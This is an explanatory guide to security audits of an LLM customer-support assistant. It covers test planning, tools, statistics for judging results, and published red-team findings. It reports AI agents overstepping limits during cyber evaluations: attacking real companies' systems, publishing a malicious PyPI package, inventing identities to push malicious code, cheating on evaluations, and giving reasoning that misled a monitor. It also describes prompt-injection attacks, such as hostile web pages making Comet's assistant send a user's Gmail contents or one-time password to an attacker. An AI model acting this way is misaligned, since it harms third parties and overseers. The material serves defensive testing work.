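OWASP says a team testing agents needs expertise in both machine learning and breaking into systems. It has also published criteria for choosing a red teaming firm, which Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises. Good signs include attacks designed for the customer's system, results that others can reproduce, and a person who verifies serious findings. Bad signs include a stock collection of known attacks that the firm passes off as its own, a promise of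 complete coverage, and tests that cover only the model's output and not its tool calls. Buyers should also ask how long the firm keeps their data and whether it sends any to outside model companies.

Until recently, buyers had no independent way to check whether a security firm understood AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, introduced an accreditation for firms that test applications built on LLMs. Buyers could easily confuse it with CREST's July standard, which is for firms that use AI to carry out penetration tests, according to IoT Insider. The accreditation is only a few months old, so a capable firm may not have it yet, and buyers should ask to see an anonymised report on an LLM application that can use tools.

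The auditors should also have no stake in the result. The assistant's developers can find many faults, but they are judging their own work. A company that sells filters has an interest in finding problems that filters solve. OpenAI offers large customers a managed red teaming service for their applications. If the shop's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would partly be examining its own product. Its knowledge of the model could still make the test useful, but the shop would need another firm to write a report it wants customers to trust. The auditors should report to someone other than the assistant's lead developer, and their fee shouldn't depend on the findings.

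### Length and price

Few firms publish prices, and those prices appear in marketing material. ImmuneBytes' *LLM Integration Audit* lists one to three weeks and $8,000 to $20,000, depending on scope. ImmuneBytes describes itself as a blockchain security firm, and its figures don't establish a market rate. Tagwercher Web Application Security's *Atlas AI, LLM Security Review* (2026), a sample report about a fictitious client, describes a shorter review, with 12 billable hours over three days and no access to source code. The review covers all ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list, which leaves an average of 72 minutes for each, and the report marks three of them as lightly covered.

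ImmuneBytes' price range equals four to ten days of the support assistant's losses at the full refund cap. An audit at those prices is reasonable, especially since the cap doesn't limit the harm from leaked addresses. If the shop can't afford the whole scope, it should have the audit test fewer of the attacker's goals but still cover the refund service and order lookup, where a mistake would do the most harm.

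### When to audit

A design review should take place before the developers write any code. The code review and penetration test need a finished system, but should end several weeks before launch so the developers can fix what the auditors find. Testing before launch matters even more when the buyer didn't write the code. Kroll describes a retailer that hired another company to build a chatbot connected to its customer database, and wants rigorous tests before the chatbot goes live.

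After launch, audits should take place when the product changes as well as at regular intervals. If the shop gives the assistant a tool that finds orders by postcode, auditors should examine that tool and every way a stranger's text could reach it. A new data source, such as customers' product reviews, needs the same attention even if the tools don't change, because anyone can write a review.

A new model can respond differently to every attack in the last audit report, so the shop should repeat all the tests that go through the model. It needn't pay for another review of the refund service's code if that code hasn't changed. The shop can only retest if it knows the model has changed, so its contract should require the model company to keep the same version or give notice before replacing it.

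## Running the tests and measuring the results

The auditors have two weeks to work with a copy of the support assistant and its code. They check permissions and code first, because these checks are quick, give definite answers and show which attacks through the model are worth trying. Then they run automated attacks, test by hand, adapt their attacks to whatever stopped them, and try to combine the weaknesses they have found into an attack that would seriously harm the shop. They can check the plan for gaps against OWASP's AI Testing Guide. Version 1.0, from November 2025, covers the application, model, data and infrastructure (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*).

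### From permissions to combined attacks

On the first day, the auditors bypass the model and send requests straight to the tools, as a manipulated assistant would: a refund of $101, a lookup of another invented customer's order, and a reply to someone who never wrote to the shop. They also compare what each key permits with what the assistant needs. A limit in conventional code treats a $101 refund the same way every time, so a few tries are enough to test it. The daily cap takes more work because its flaw appears only when two refunds arrive at almost the same moment, so the auditors send many pairs of simultaneous requests.

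These checks catch excessive permissions, missing limits and older kinds of flaw. OWASP recommends combining them with AI red teaming, because the server behind an agent's tools may be vulnerable to attacks such as SQL injection. But the checks can't measure how often a hostile email would get the model to make a bad request.

To measure that, the auditors run automated suites. Three well-known ones are open source:

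- garak, from NVIDIA, sends a model large sets of stored attacks and scores the replies.
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, can spread an attack over several messages, with another model writing each message in response to the last reply.
- promptfoo runs test cases against an application, including ones the developers wrote themselves, and compares the output with what they specified.

Such suites catch known attacks, and can repeat each one often enough to expose those that work only one time in fifty. They are weaker at testing how an agent uses tools. The Cloud Security Alliance evaluated PyRIT for testing agents and found that it doesn't run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its limits. The shop's auditors therefore have to write code that delivers each attack as an email and then reads the refund records. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project,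 is meant to help by letting a team turn known ways of abusing an agent into repeatable tests of whether the application enforces its controls.

Testing by hand catches problems specific to the product. An auditor who has read the code knows that gift messages reach the model, so she can put an attack there, which a standard test suite would never do. She also tests for failures that can happen without an attacker. OWASP suggests overfilling the context, making tools fail and interrupting tasks halfway. For example, the refund service might pay $38 but fail to confirm it, so the assistant requests the refund again. The $100 limit would allow the second payment, so she checks that another rule stops it.

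When an attack fails, the auditor finds out why. The filter may have held back the email, the model may have ignored the planted instruction, or the refund service may have rejected the request. She might then make a blocked email look more like ordinary business, or request a refund below the limit. This is slow but necessary, because defences that stop known attacks often fail against adapted ones.

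Finally, they try to link weaknesses that look minor. Suppose they have found three:

- Gift messages reach the model.
- The email tool allows links to any page on the shop's own website.
- An old page on that website forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains.

A developer could reasonably postpone fixing any one of these, but together they make the gift-message attack possible again. This time the reply contains a link instead of an image, and when the recipient clicks it, her home address is sent to the attacker's server. The auditors will probably find this only if they try to steal an address by working through all three parts of the system.

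### What adapting the attacks can change

A US government experiment shows how much difference this can make. CAISI published it in January 2025, so the results are for an old model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

The experiment used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and plants an attacker's task in the material the agent reads. In one example from *AgentDojo*, the user wants a summary of an article that a colleague posted in a chat channel, while an attacker might want the agent to send someone a link to an outside website. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

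This version of the model resisted previously tested attacks much better than the one before it. CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, to write new attacks for this version. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, which the team had not designed them for.

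CAISI's average attack success rate across five injected tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts, but the tasks differed greatly in both success rate and potential harm. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. It was much less likely to steal and delete the user's largest files and then send a ransom demand, though that risk is still too serious for a company to ignore. An auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

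Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met conditions for hiding it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. No model resisted every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

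These rates can't be compared directly with the 81% because they include every failed idea the competitors tried, whereas the 81% measures a single finished attack. The competitors could also see the whole conversation, which someone emailing the shop can't see.

The most useful result for the shop's auditors may be how well attacks carry over to other models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The auditors should therefore start with attacks that have beaten resistant models and keep their collection current. The competition now recurs, with rounds as late as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

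### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the auditors send 300 injected emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

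For 300 attempts with no successful attack, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

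Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. A single success in the 300 attempts would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The shop's agreement allows 10,000 test emails and names four goals for the attackers. Making 3,000 attempts at each goal would take 12,000 emails. The auditors can avoid sending most of these by testing the refund limits directly at the refund service. They can then use the emails to test for harms that no conventional code prevents, such as a false promise of a 90-day returns period.

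The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeating the same few emails breaks that assumption. Suppose 5% of wordings always work against the assistant and the rest never do. An auditor who picks ten wordings at random and sends each one 30 times has a 60% chance of picking none that work. She would then see no successes and report an upper bound of 1%, when the true rate across wordings is 5%. If she sent 300 different wordings once each, her chance of missing the problem would be about one in five million.

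CAISI's repeated attempts show the same effect. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing when CAISI repeated them. Auditors therefore need to test many wordings and run each one several times.

Even 300 different wordings cover only the kinds of attack the auditors chose to include, so the bound doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker, who can use other kinds. CAISI would not have learned about the new attacks by running more tests with old ones. After 3,000 attempts with the best existing attack, it could have been confident that this attack's success rate was between about 10% and 12%, but the new attack would still have succeeded 81% of the time.

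The auditors should state which attacks their upper bound on the success rate covers. They might write that none of 300 differently worded emails, drawn from two named collections, led this version of the assistant to issue an improper refund, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% for emails of that kind. They should report their adaptive attacks separately, including how long they spent and what they knew about the system. A statistical bound would mean little for these attacks, because each attempt depends on what the previous one revealed.

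### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Auditors often use another model to judge which of several thousand attempts worked, and that model makes mistakes. When successes are rare, counting even a small share of failed attempts as successes can greatly inflate the measured success rate.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 attempts succeed. A grader that recognises 90% of successes will find nine of the ten. If it also wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes, it adds about 20 more. The reported success rate would then be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the recorded successes would be false.

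If the auditors know how often the grader errs, they can correct for it. Let $R$ be the reported rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The true rate $s$ is then

$$s = \frac{R - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

To estimate $t$ and $f$, a person grades a sample without seeing the model's verdicts. A random sample will contain very few successful attacks, so the auditors should add some known ones, such as records of attacks they have already confirmed. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing model graders.

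Missed successes matter most when the reported result is zero. If the grader detects only half of the successes, 300 attempts with none recorded give an upper bound of about 2% on the true success rate, compared with about 1% for a perfect grader.

The auditors can avoid many grading errors by looking at what the system did. The assistant might claim to have issued a refund when it didn't, or send a polite reply that contains a customer's address inside a link. A short program can detect both by checking the refund records and the outgoing email. To make leaks easy to find, the auditors give each invented customer an address that appears nowhere else and search all outgoing data for it. An attacker could disguise the address by encoding it, so a person should also read a sample of the messages.

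The auditors should count the improper refunds the model requests as well as those the refund service pays. Suppose 12 of 300 emails make the model request an improper refund and the service pays one. The manipulation rate is 4% and the rate of actual loss is 0.3%. If the auditors reported only the 0.3%, the shop wouldn't notice how much it depends on the refund service's checks. A developer who later relaxed one of those checks could raise the loss rate to as much as 4%.

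A model or a person still has to grade harms that consist entirely of words, such as an insult or an invented returns policy. The grader should receive the shop's actual policy along with the reply. It also helps to warn the grader that the reply may contain an attacker's text, because an injection can manipulate a grader too.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can do much of this work themselves, since they can read code, write attack programs and keep trying for hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. By December, newer models were reliably breaking into a much harder network.

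AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this newer network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

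Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is still very high. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. With the safeguards on, the same model may refuse part of an auditor's work.

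Agents also find unknown flaws in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

The shop's auditors could reasonably have an agent review the code and attack the test system before testing by hand. Even several runs at $168 each would cost little compared with the audit. AISI has used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. But the results on breaking into a company network don't show how well an agent would find prompt injections in a shop's assistant, which is a different task.

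A person also has to reproduce whatever the agent reports. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. At the shop, an agent might change the refund limit in the test copy and then report that the assistant had exceeded it. The auditors should restore a clean copy and repeat the attack before recording a finding.

### Tests that reached real systems

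An agent trying to break into a test system may attack a real one instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened in a partner's test environment. Anthropic's models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

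Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic discovered these incidents only when it reviewed old records, and the two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

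Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. In September it reported a fourth incident, and it now thinks the models also interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The model's explanations also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after a run. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Auditors who use a model to grade another agent's work should give the grading model the agent's actions and their results, and treat the agent's account of them with suspicion.

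Correct settings would not have prevented every incident. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, but nobody had set up monitoring of the tests themselves. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

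Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now requires of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. At the shop, auditors who use an agent could apply the same precautions like this:

- The agent runs in a sandbox that can reach only the test copy and the model company's service. The auditors keep the key for that service outside the sandbox and check the connections before every run.
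- Before the real test, they have the agent try to escape from the sandbox, with no internet access and a person watching. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The prompt lists the systems and actions that are in scope. It puts limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that there is no internet access could turn out to be false.
- A monitor that has the agreed scope follows the agent's actions and network traffic during the run. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

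Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that a task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around the rules. AISI had the same problem when faulty prompts made some of its tasks look unsolvable within the rules. An auditor can't guarantee a solution, since the shop's assistant may not have the flaw she is looking for, so she should tell the agent that finding nothing is an acceptable result, and limit its time and spending.

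The test copy needs isolation too, because the assistant can send email. An agent that takes control of the assistant could email real people without leaving its own sandbox. The auditors should redirect all outgoing mail to a test mailbox and give the invented customers addresses at a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com.

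## What published audits and vulnerability studies have found

The shop's auditors can use other testers' published findings to decide which attacks to try first. Detailed accounts of a single audit are rare, but there is one for Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity.

### The audit of Comet

Comet has an AI assistant in a sidebar. It can read the page on the screen, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, even on websites where the user is logged in. Perplexity hired a security firm to test these features before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work, which took place in April 2025:

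1. The auditors divided Comet into two trust zones. The user's computer held the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chats and the agent's sessions.
2. They identified the tools that could carry data between the zones. The assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the history.
3. They worked out what an attacker could do with those tools, such as taking private data from a site where the user was logged in.
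4. They built working attacks. In each one, the user asks for a summary of a page that the attacker controls, and the assistant opens the user's Gmail and sends the contents to the attacker's server.

The attacks presented the page's instructions in four ways, often in combination: as directions for writing the summary, as part of a security check, as a message from the system, and as a request from the user.

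Small details could decide whether an attack worked. One page displayed a fake warning with three accidental misspellings. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tried only the correct spelling, they would have concluded that the assistant could resist this attack.

All of these attacks relied on the assistant taking instructions from a stranger's page while having access to the user's email. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what the user can see on another. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that this protection is useless here because the assistant opens the second website itself, with all the user's rights.

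Trail of Bits makes five recommendations to companies that add AI to a product:

- Map trust boundaries and data flows before launch.
- Treat the system prompt, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust.
- Build a library of prompt injections and regularly test the product with it.
- Give the agent only the permissions it needs.
- Validate and monitor the model's input like any other user input.

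Developers can only partly separate the levels of trust, because current models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart. Narrower permissions would have helped Comet more than this separation, because a stranger's page can't make the assistant leak emails if the assistant can't open Gmail while summarising the page.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the audit with helping to close these gaps before launch. But on July 25, 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's employer, Brave, reported another attack of the same kind. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had an interest in finding one. Text hidden in a Reddit comment made the assistant read a one-time password in the user's Gmail and post it as a reply, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work on August 13, but further tests showed that it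 didn't fully prevent such attacks. In October, Brave slipped instructions to the assistant through nearly invisible text in a screenshot, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

Perplexity may well have blocked every attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, but an attacker could still find other ways to word or hide an instruction, and the assistant could still open Gmail. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that Perplexity has since built a filter that detects 91% of injections by its own figures, so an attacker who keeps trying could still get one through.

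### What testers find across many products

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) draws on tests of Microsoft's products by the company's own red team. The team had carried out 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Applications and features made up 45% of the products tested, models made up 24%, and the rest were plugins and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

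The first of the paper's eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people use it. Another covers both old and new security risks, and one case study describes an ordinary flaw caused by an outdated component.

Microsoft's red team has since spent a year attacking agents in live use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven kinds of failure to an April 2025 list. Some of them require several agents that trust each other, or a long session in which early text affects later decisions. These matter less to the shop because its support assistant works alone and handles each email separately.

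Other results do apply to the shop's assistant. Instructions in outside content were the red team's most reliable way into a system. The team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Many of its most damaging attacks depended on learning how the agent worked, which the testers could often do just by asking it. A stranger could ask the shop's assistant which refunds need approval, then request one just below the threshold. Microsoft uses phrases such as "very high frequency" to describe how often attacks succeeded and doesn't say how many systems it tested, so outsiders can't calculate success rates.

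In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team listed its three most significant findings from dozens of applications that it had tested before release:

- Applications run code that the model wrote, for example to draw a chart or query a database, without isolating it properly. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write malicious code. The team recommends having the model choose from a fixed list of safe functions, or running its code in a sandbox.
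- Retrieval gives people documents they have no right to see. The permissions may be wrong in the original store, or the copy used for retrieval may ignore them or update them too late. Too many people may also be able to add documents, which allows indirect injections.
- Replies can contain images or links that carry private data to an attacker. A researcher publicised this problem in mid-2023, and the team still finds it.

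The consulting firm cirosec regularly finds websites with a missing or badly configured content security policy, which tells a browser where a page may load images and other content from. Testers usually rate this as a minor flaw. In one recent assessment, however, the policy allowed images from an attacker's server, so a prompt injection could use an image to steal customers' email addresses.

Kroll carried out more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025 and often found prompt injection. At an online pharmacy, its testers got past a filter and made an assistant give wrong information about medicines. The assistant only answered questions, so limiting its tools would not have prevented the harm.

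### Familiar flaws in the public record

The public record of software flaws gives a different impression. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM-related software. An advisory is a public notice that certain versions of a software package contain a flaw. It usually identifies the type of coding mistake, using a standard list called the Common Weakness Enumeration. These types were the most frequent:

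| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Make the program run his code | 24 |
| Command injection | Add his own commands to those the program issues | 22, plus 19 for operating system commands |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Hide code in stored data that the program loads | 22 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 18 |

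All of these types of coding mistake are older than LLMs, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type specific to LLM software. Publishers had already fixed about 80% of the flaws when the researchers collected the data.

The researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand using OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks, allowing more than one label for each. They labelled 44 advisories as supply chain, 20 as excessive agency, 18 as prompt injection and none as misinformation. Supply chain was probably the most common label partly because every advisory in the database concerns a package that other people install.

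Practitioners can rank prompt injection first even though code injection is the most common flaw in the advisories, because the two lists classify different things. The weakness type identifies the mistake in the code, while OWASP's entry describes how the application comes to harm. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influenced the input that a model passed to a tool, which executed it unchecked. A programmer would call this an ordinary injection flaw, but on OWASP's list it counts as prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. Of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, 13 also had at least one of the other two labels.

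Advisories also leave out private applications like the support assistant, although OWASP's voters do consider such applications. The shop can learn from an advisory that its attachment reader has a flaw, but not that its assistant follows instructions in gift messages.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model. Five researchers checked 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 such flaws (1.4%). They also report that a model was necessary in only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in the earlier supply chain study by Ma, Quan and colleagues. But 21 of the 41 were rated critical, the highest severity, a much larger share than among the other vulnerabilities. In 27 of the 41, the application ran code or a database query that the model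 had generated. This helps explain the high ratings, because an attacker who can run code may be able to take over the whole machine.

Flaws of this kind may also be rarely reported because few people have looked for them. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, began an audit of 25 popular open-source AI projects. Only 13 of the projects had disclosed any vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and only one of those vulnerabilities was related to OWASP's LLM risks. The auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on the other 12 projects. They then spent four hours reading each project's code and found ten AI-specific flaws in total.

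One of the ten was a simple programming mistake. The application joined all messages into one text, with markers to show which came from the system and which from a user. It didn't remove markers that users typed themselves, so a user could disguise a message as a system instruction. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary code, even though they can't stop a well-written email from changing what a model does.

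The projects also neglected basic precautions. Nineteen of the 25 didn't use a program to search their code for security flaws, 20 depended on libraries with known vulnerabilities, and 16 had no policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw. Without such a policy, flaws are less likely to become public. The figures date from late 2024 and early 2025, so some projects may have improved.

### Serious findings and how many get fixed

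Penetration tests examine working applications, including private ones. The largest set of results comes from Cobalt, which sells such tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests from nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM applications as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests.

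These percentages are shares of findings, so they don't show that LLM applications have nearly three times as many serious flaws. If a tester reports 10 findings in an LLM application and 30 in an ordinary website, about three are serious in the first and about four in the second. The share for LLM applications might also be higher because testers spend their time on prompt injection and record fewer minor flaws, or because they rate unfamiliar problems more severely.

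In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of the findings, unsafe handling of output for 10.2%, disclosure of sensitive information for 6.2% and excessive agency for 4%. The prompt injection share is about twice the 18% that Shifat and colleagues found in GitHub advisories, although the categories don't match exactly. Cobalt's testers try to manipulate each application's model, whereas someone who reports a flaw in a package may never have run a model with it.

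Cobalt's clients fixed 38% of the serious findings in AI and LLM applications, up from 21% a year earlier. The 38% rate was the lowest for any type of test, compared with 77% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that 31% of serious findings overall were unresolved the year before, which implies that clients had fixed 69% overall, compared with the 21% for AI and LLM applications.

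In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman blames the low rate mainly on problems inside the models, which security teams often can't fix themselves. This is plausible, because a developer can quickly correct a faulty database query but can't rewrite a supplier's model. Ollman recommends limiting the data a model can reach, which fits the other evidence. He also recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells.

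The 38% may understate how much protection clients have added. Suppose a tester manipulates the shop's assistant into requesting a bad refund, and the developers then make the refund service reject such requests. The assistant will still make the request, so one tester might mark the finding as fixed while another leaves it open.

The median time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt sees this as progress, arguing that clients used to fix only the easy problems and now tackle harder ones. That would raise the median even if nobody worked more slowly, and it is consistent with the higher fix rate. But the median would also rise if clients had become slower.

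All of these results come from organisations that chose to hire Cobalt and chose which applications to test. They may be more careful than most companies, or may have submitted the applications that worried them most. Cyentia did its own analysis, but Cobalt supplied the data and is its partner on the report. The report also doesn't show how many of the 16,500 tests involved AI. The exact percentages therefore may not hold for other companies. The gap in fix rates is more convincing, because it was large in both years and there is a good reason to expect it.

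### Which weaknesses an ordinary audit would catch

The same few weaknesses keep appearing in these sources. An auditor who reviews code and tests websites but has never worked with LLMs would catch some of them:

| Recurring weakness | Would an ordinary software audit catch it? |
|---|---|
| Outdated libraries, missing login checks, access to files outside the permitted folder | Yes |
| Keys and document stores that give too much access | Usually, if the auditor tests what each user can reach |
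| Model-written code or database queries that run unchecked | Often, if the auditor treats the model's output as untrusted |
| Replies that load outside images or contain arbitrary links | Yes, but she might rate this as minor |
| Outside text that makes the model misuse a tool or mislead a user | Rarely, because the surrounding code may work exactly as its developers intended |
| People who approve harmful actions | Rarely, because the approval screen may also work as intended |

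An ordinary audit would therefore prevent some of the most serious attacks. If an application never runs the model's output as code, a successful injection can do much less damage. But an ordinary auditor would probably have missed the main problem with the Comet browser, because it was opening pages, reading them and sending requests as designed. The problem only became apparent when someone tested what a hostile page could make the assistant do.

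### What unpublished audits may hide

Most audit reports stay private because they describe weaknesses in a client's product. Even firms that favour openness publish few of them. Trail of Bits writes "We publish everything" in *AI/ML Security and Safety*, meaning its methods and findings, but lists only two public assessments of AI systems there, both from 2023. They cover an image recognition model and a file format for storing models. The account of the Comet audit appeared ten months after the work and does not give the number of attempts each attack took or how often it succeeded.

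Firms that sell security tests have more reason to publish their most dramatic successes than the tests in which every attack failed, which makes LLM applications look easier to break than they are. Their clients have a reason to keep quiet about flaws they haven't fixed, and Cobalt's data suggest that most serious flaws found in LLM applications go unfixed. Some of the worst weaknesses may therefore be missing from public accounts. Nobody outside these firms can tell which effect is larger.

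The shop can make its published summary more useful to other companies by counting failed attacks as well as successful ones.

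## Rating, fixing and retesting the findings

At the end of the two weeks, the auditors give the shop a list of *findings*. Each finding describes a weakness, the evidence for it, its severity and a recommended fix. The developers have to reproduce each one, perhaps after the auditors have left. This is harder than with ordinary software because a model's output is random. If an attack fails five times in a row, the flaw may be gone, the developer may be using a different model version, or the attack may work only one time in fifty.

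In one finding, the developers wrote the shop's 30-day limit on automatic refunds into the system prompt, but the refund service checks only the $100 limit and the daily cap. A customer whose kettle arrived eight months ago can therefore get his money back if his email convinces the model that it came last week.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact model version, system prompt 14, refund service build 212, filter on |
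| Attacker's starting access | A customer with an old order, writing from his own address |
| Steps | Send the attached email, then look for the order number in the refund records |
| Attempts and successes | 200 runs of the same email; the model requested the refund in 4, and the service paid all 4 |
| Harm reached | $38 for an eight-month-old kettle; up to $2,000 a day if many customers copy the email |
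| Requirement broken | A person, or a fixed rule outside the model, confirms every refund |
| Fix | The refund service reads the delivery date, price and earlier refunds from the order record, and refuses any refund that breaks the rule |

Commercial reports can omit some of this. In the sample report by Tagwercher Web Application Security, the first finding includes the steps, an example of the traffic, the business impact and four fixes, but not the model version or the number of attempts. Without those two details, a client who failed to reproduce the finding wouldn't know what to conclude.

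### A score from CVSS

Most of the software industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. The current version is 4.0, and its rules are in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). FIRST is a non-profit that supports security incident teams. The person scoring a flaw answers questions about how an attacker would exploit it and what damage would follow. For the refund email, the auditors answer:

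- Attack vector: network, because anyone can send email from anywhere.
- Attack complexity: low.
- Attack requirements: none.
- Privileges required: low, because the attacker needs an old order in his own name.
- User interaction: none, because nobody else has to do anything.
- Impact: a low loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker can make limited changes to the shop's data. There is no loss of confidentiality or availability.

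The result is 5.3, or medium. Readers can check it with NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

An attack that works one time in fifty fits this scheme badly. According to FIRST, attack complexity does not depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. Attack requirements might cover it, because auditors should answer "present" if an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and may need several launches. FIRST's example is a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two events happen at almost the same moment. A model's random choice of words is arguably similar, but it is part of every run rather than a special condition, so the auditors answered "none". If they had answered "present", the score would have been 2.3, or low.

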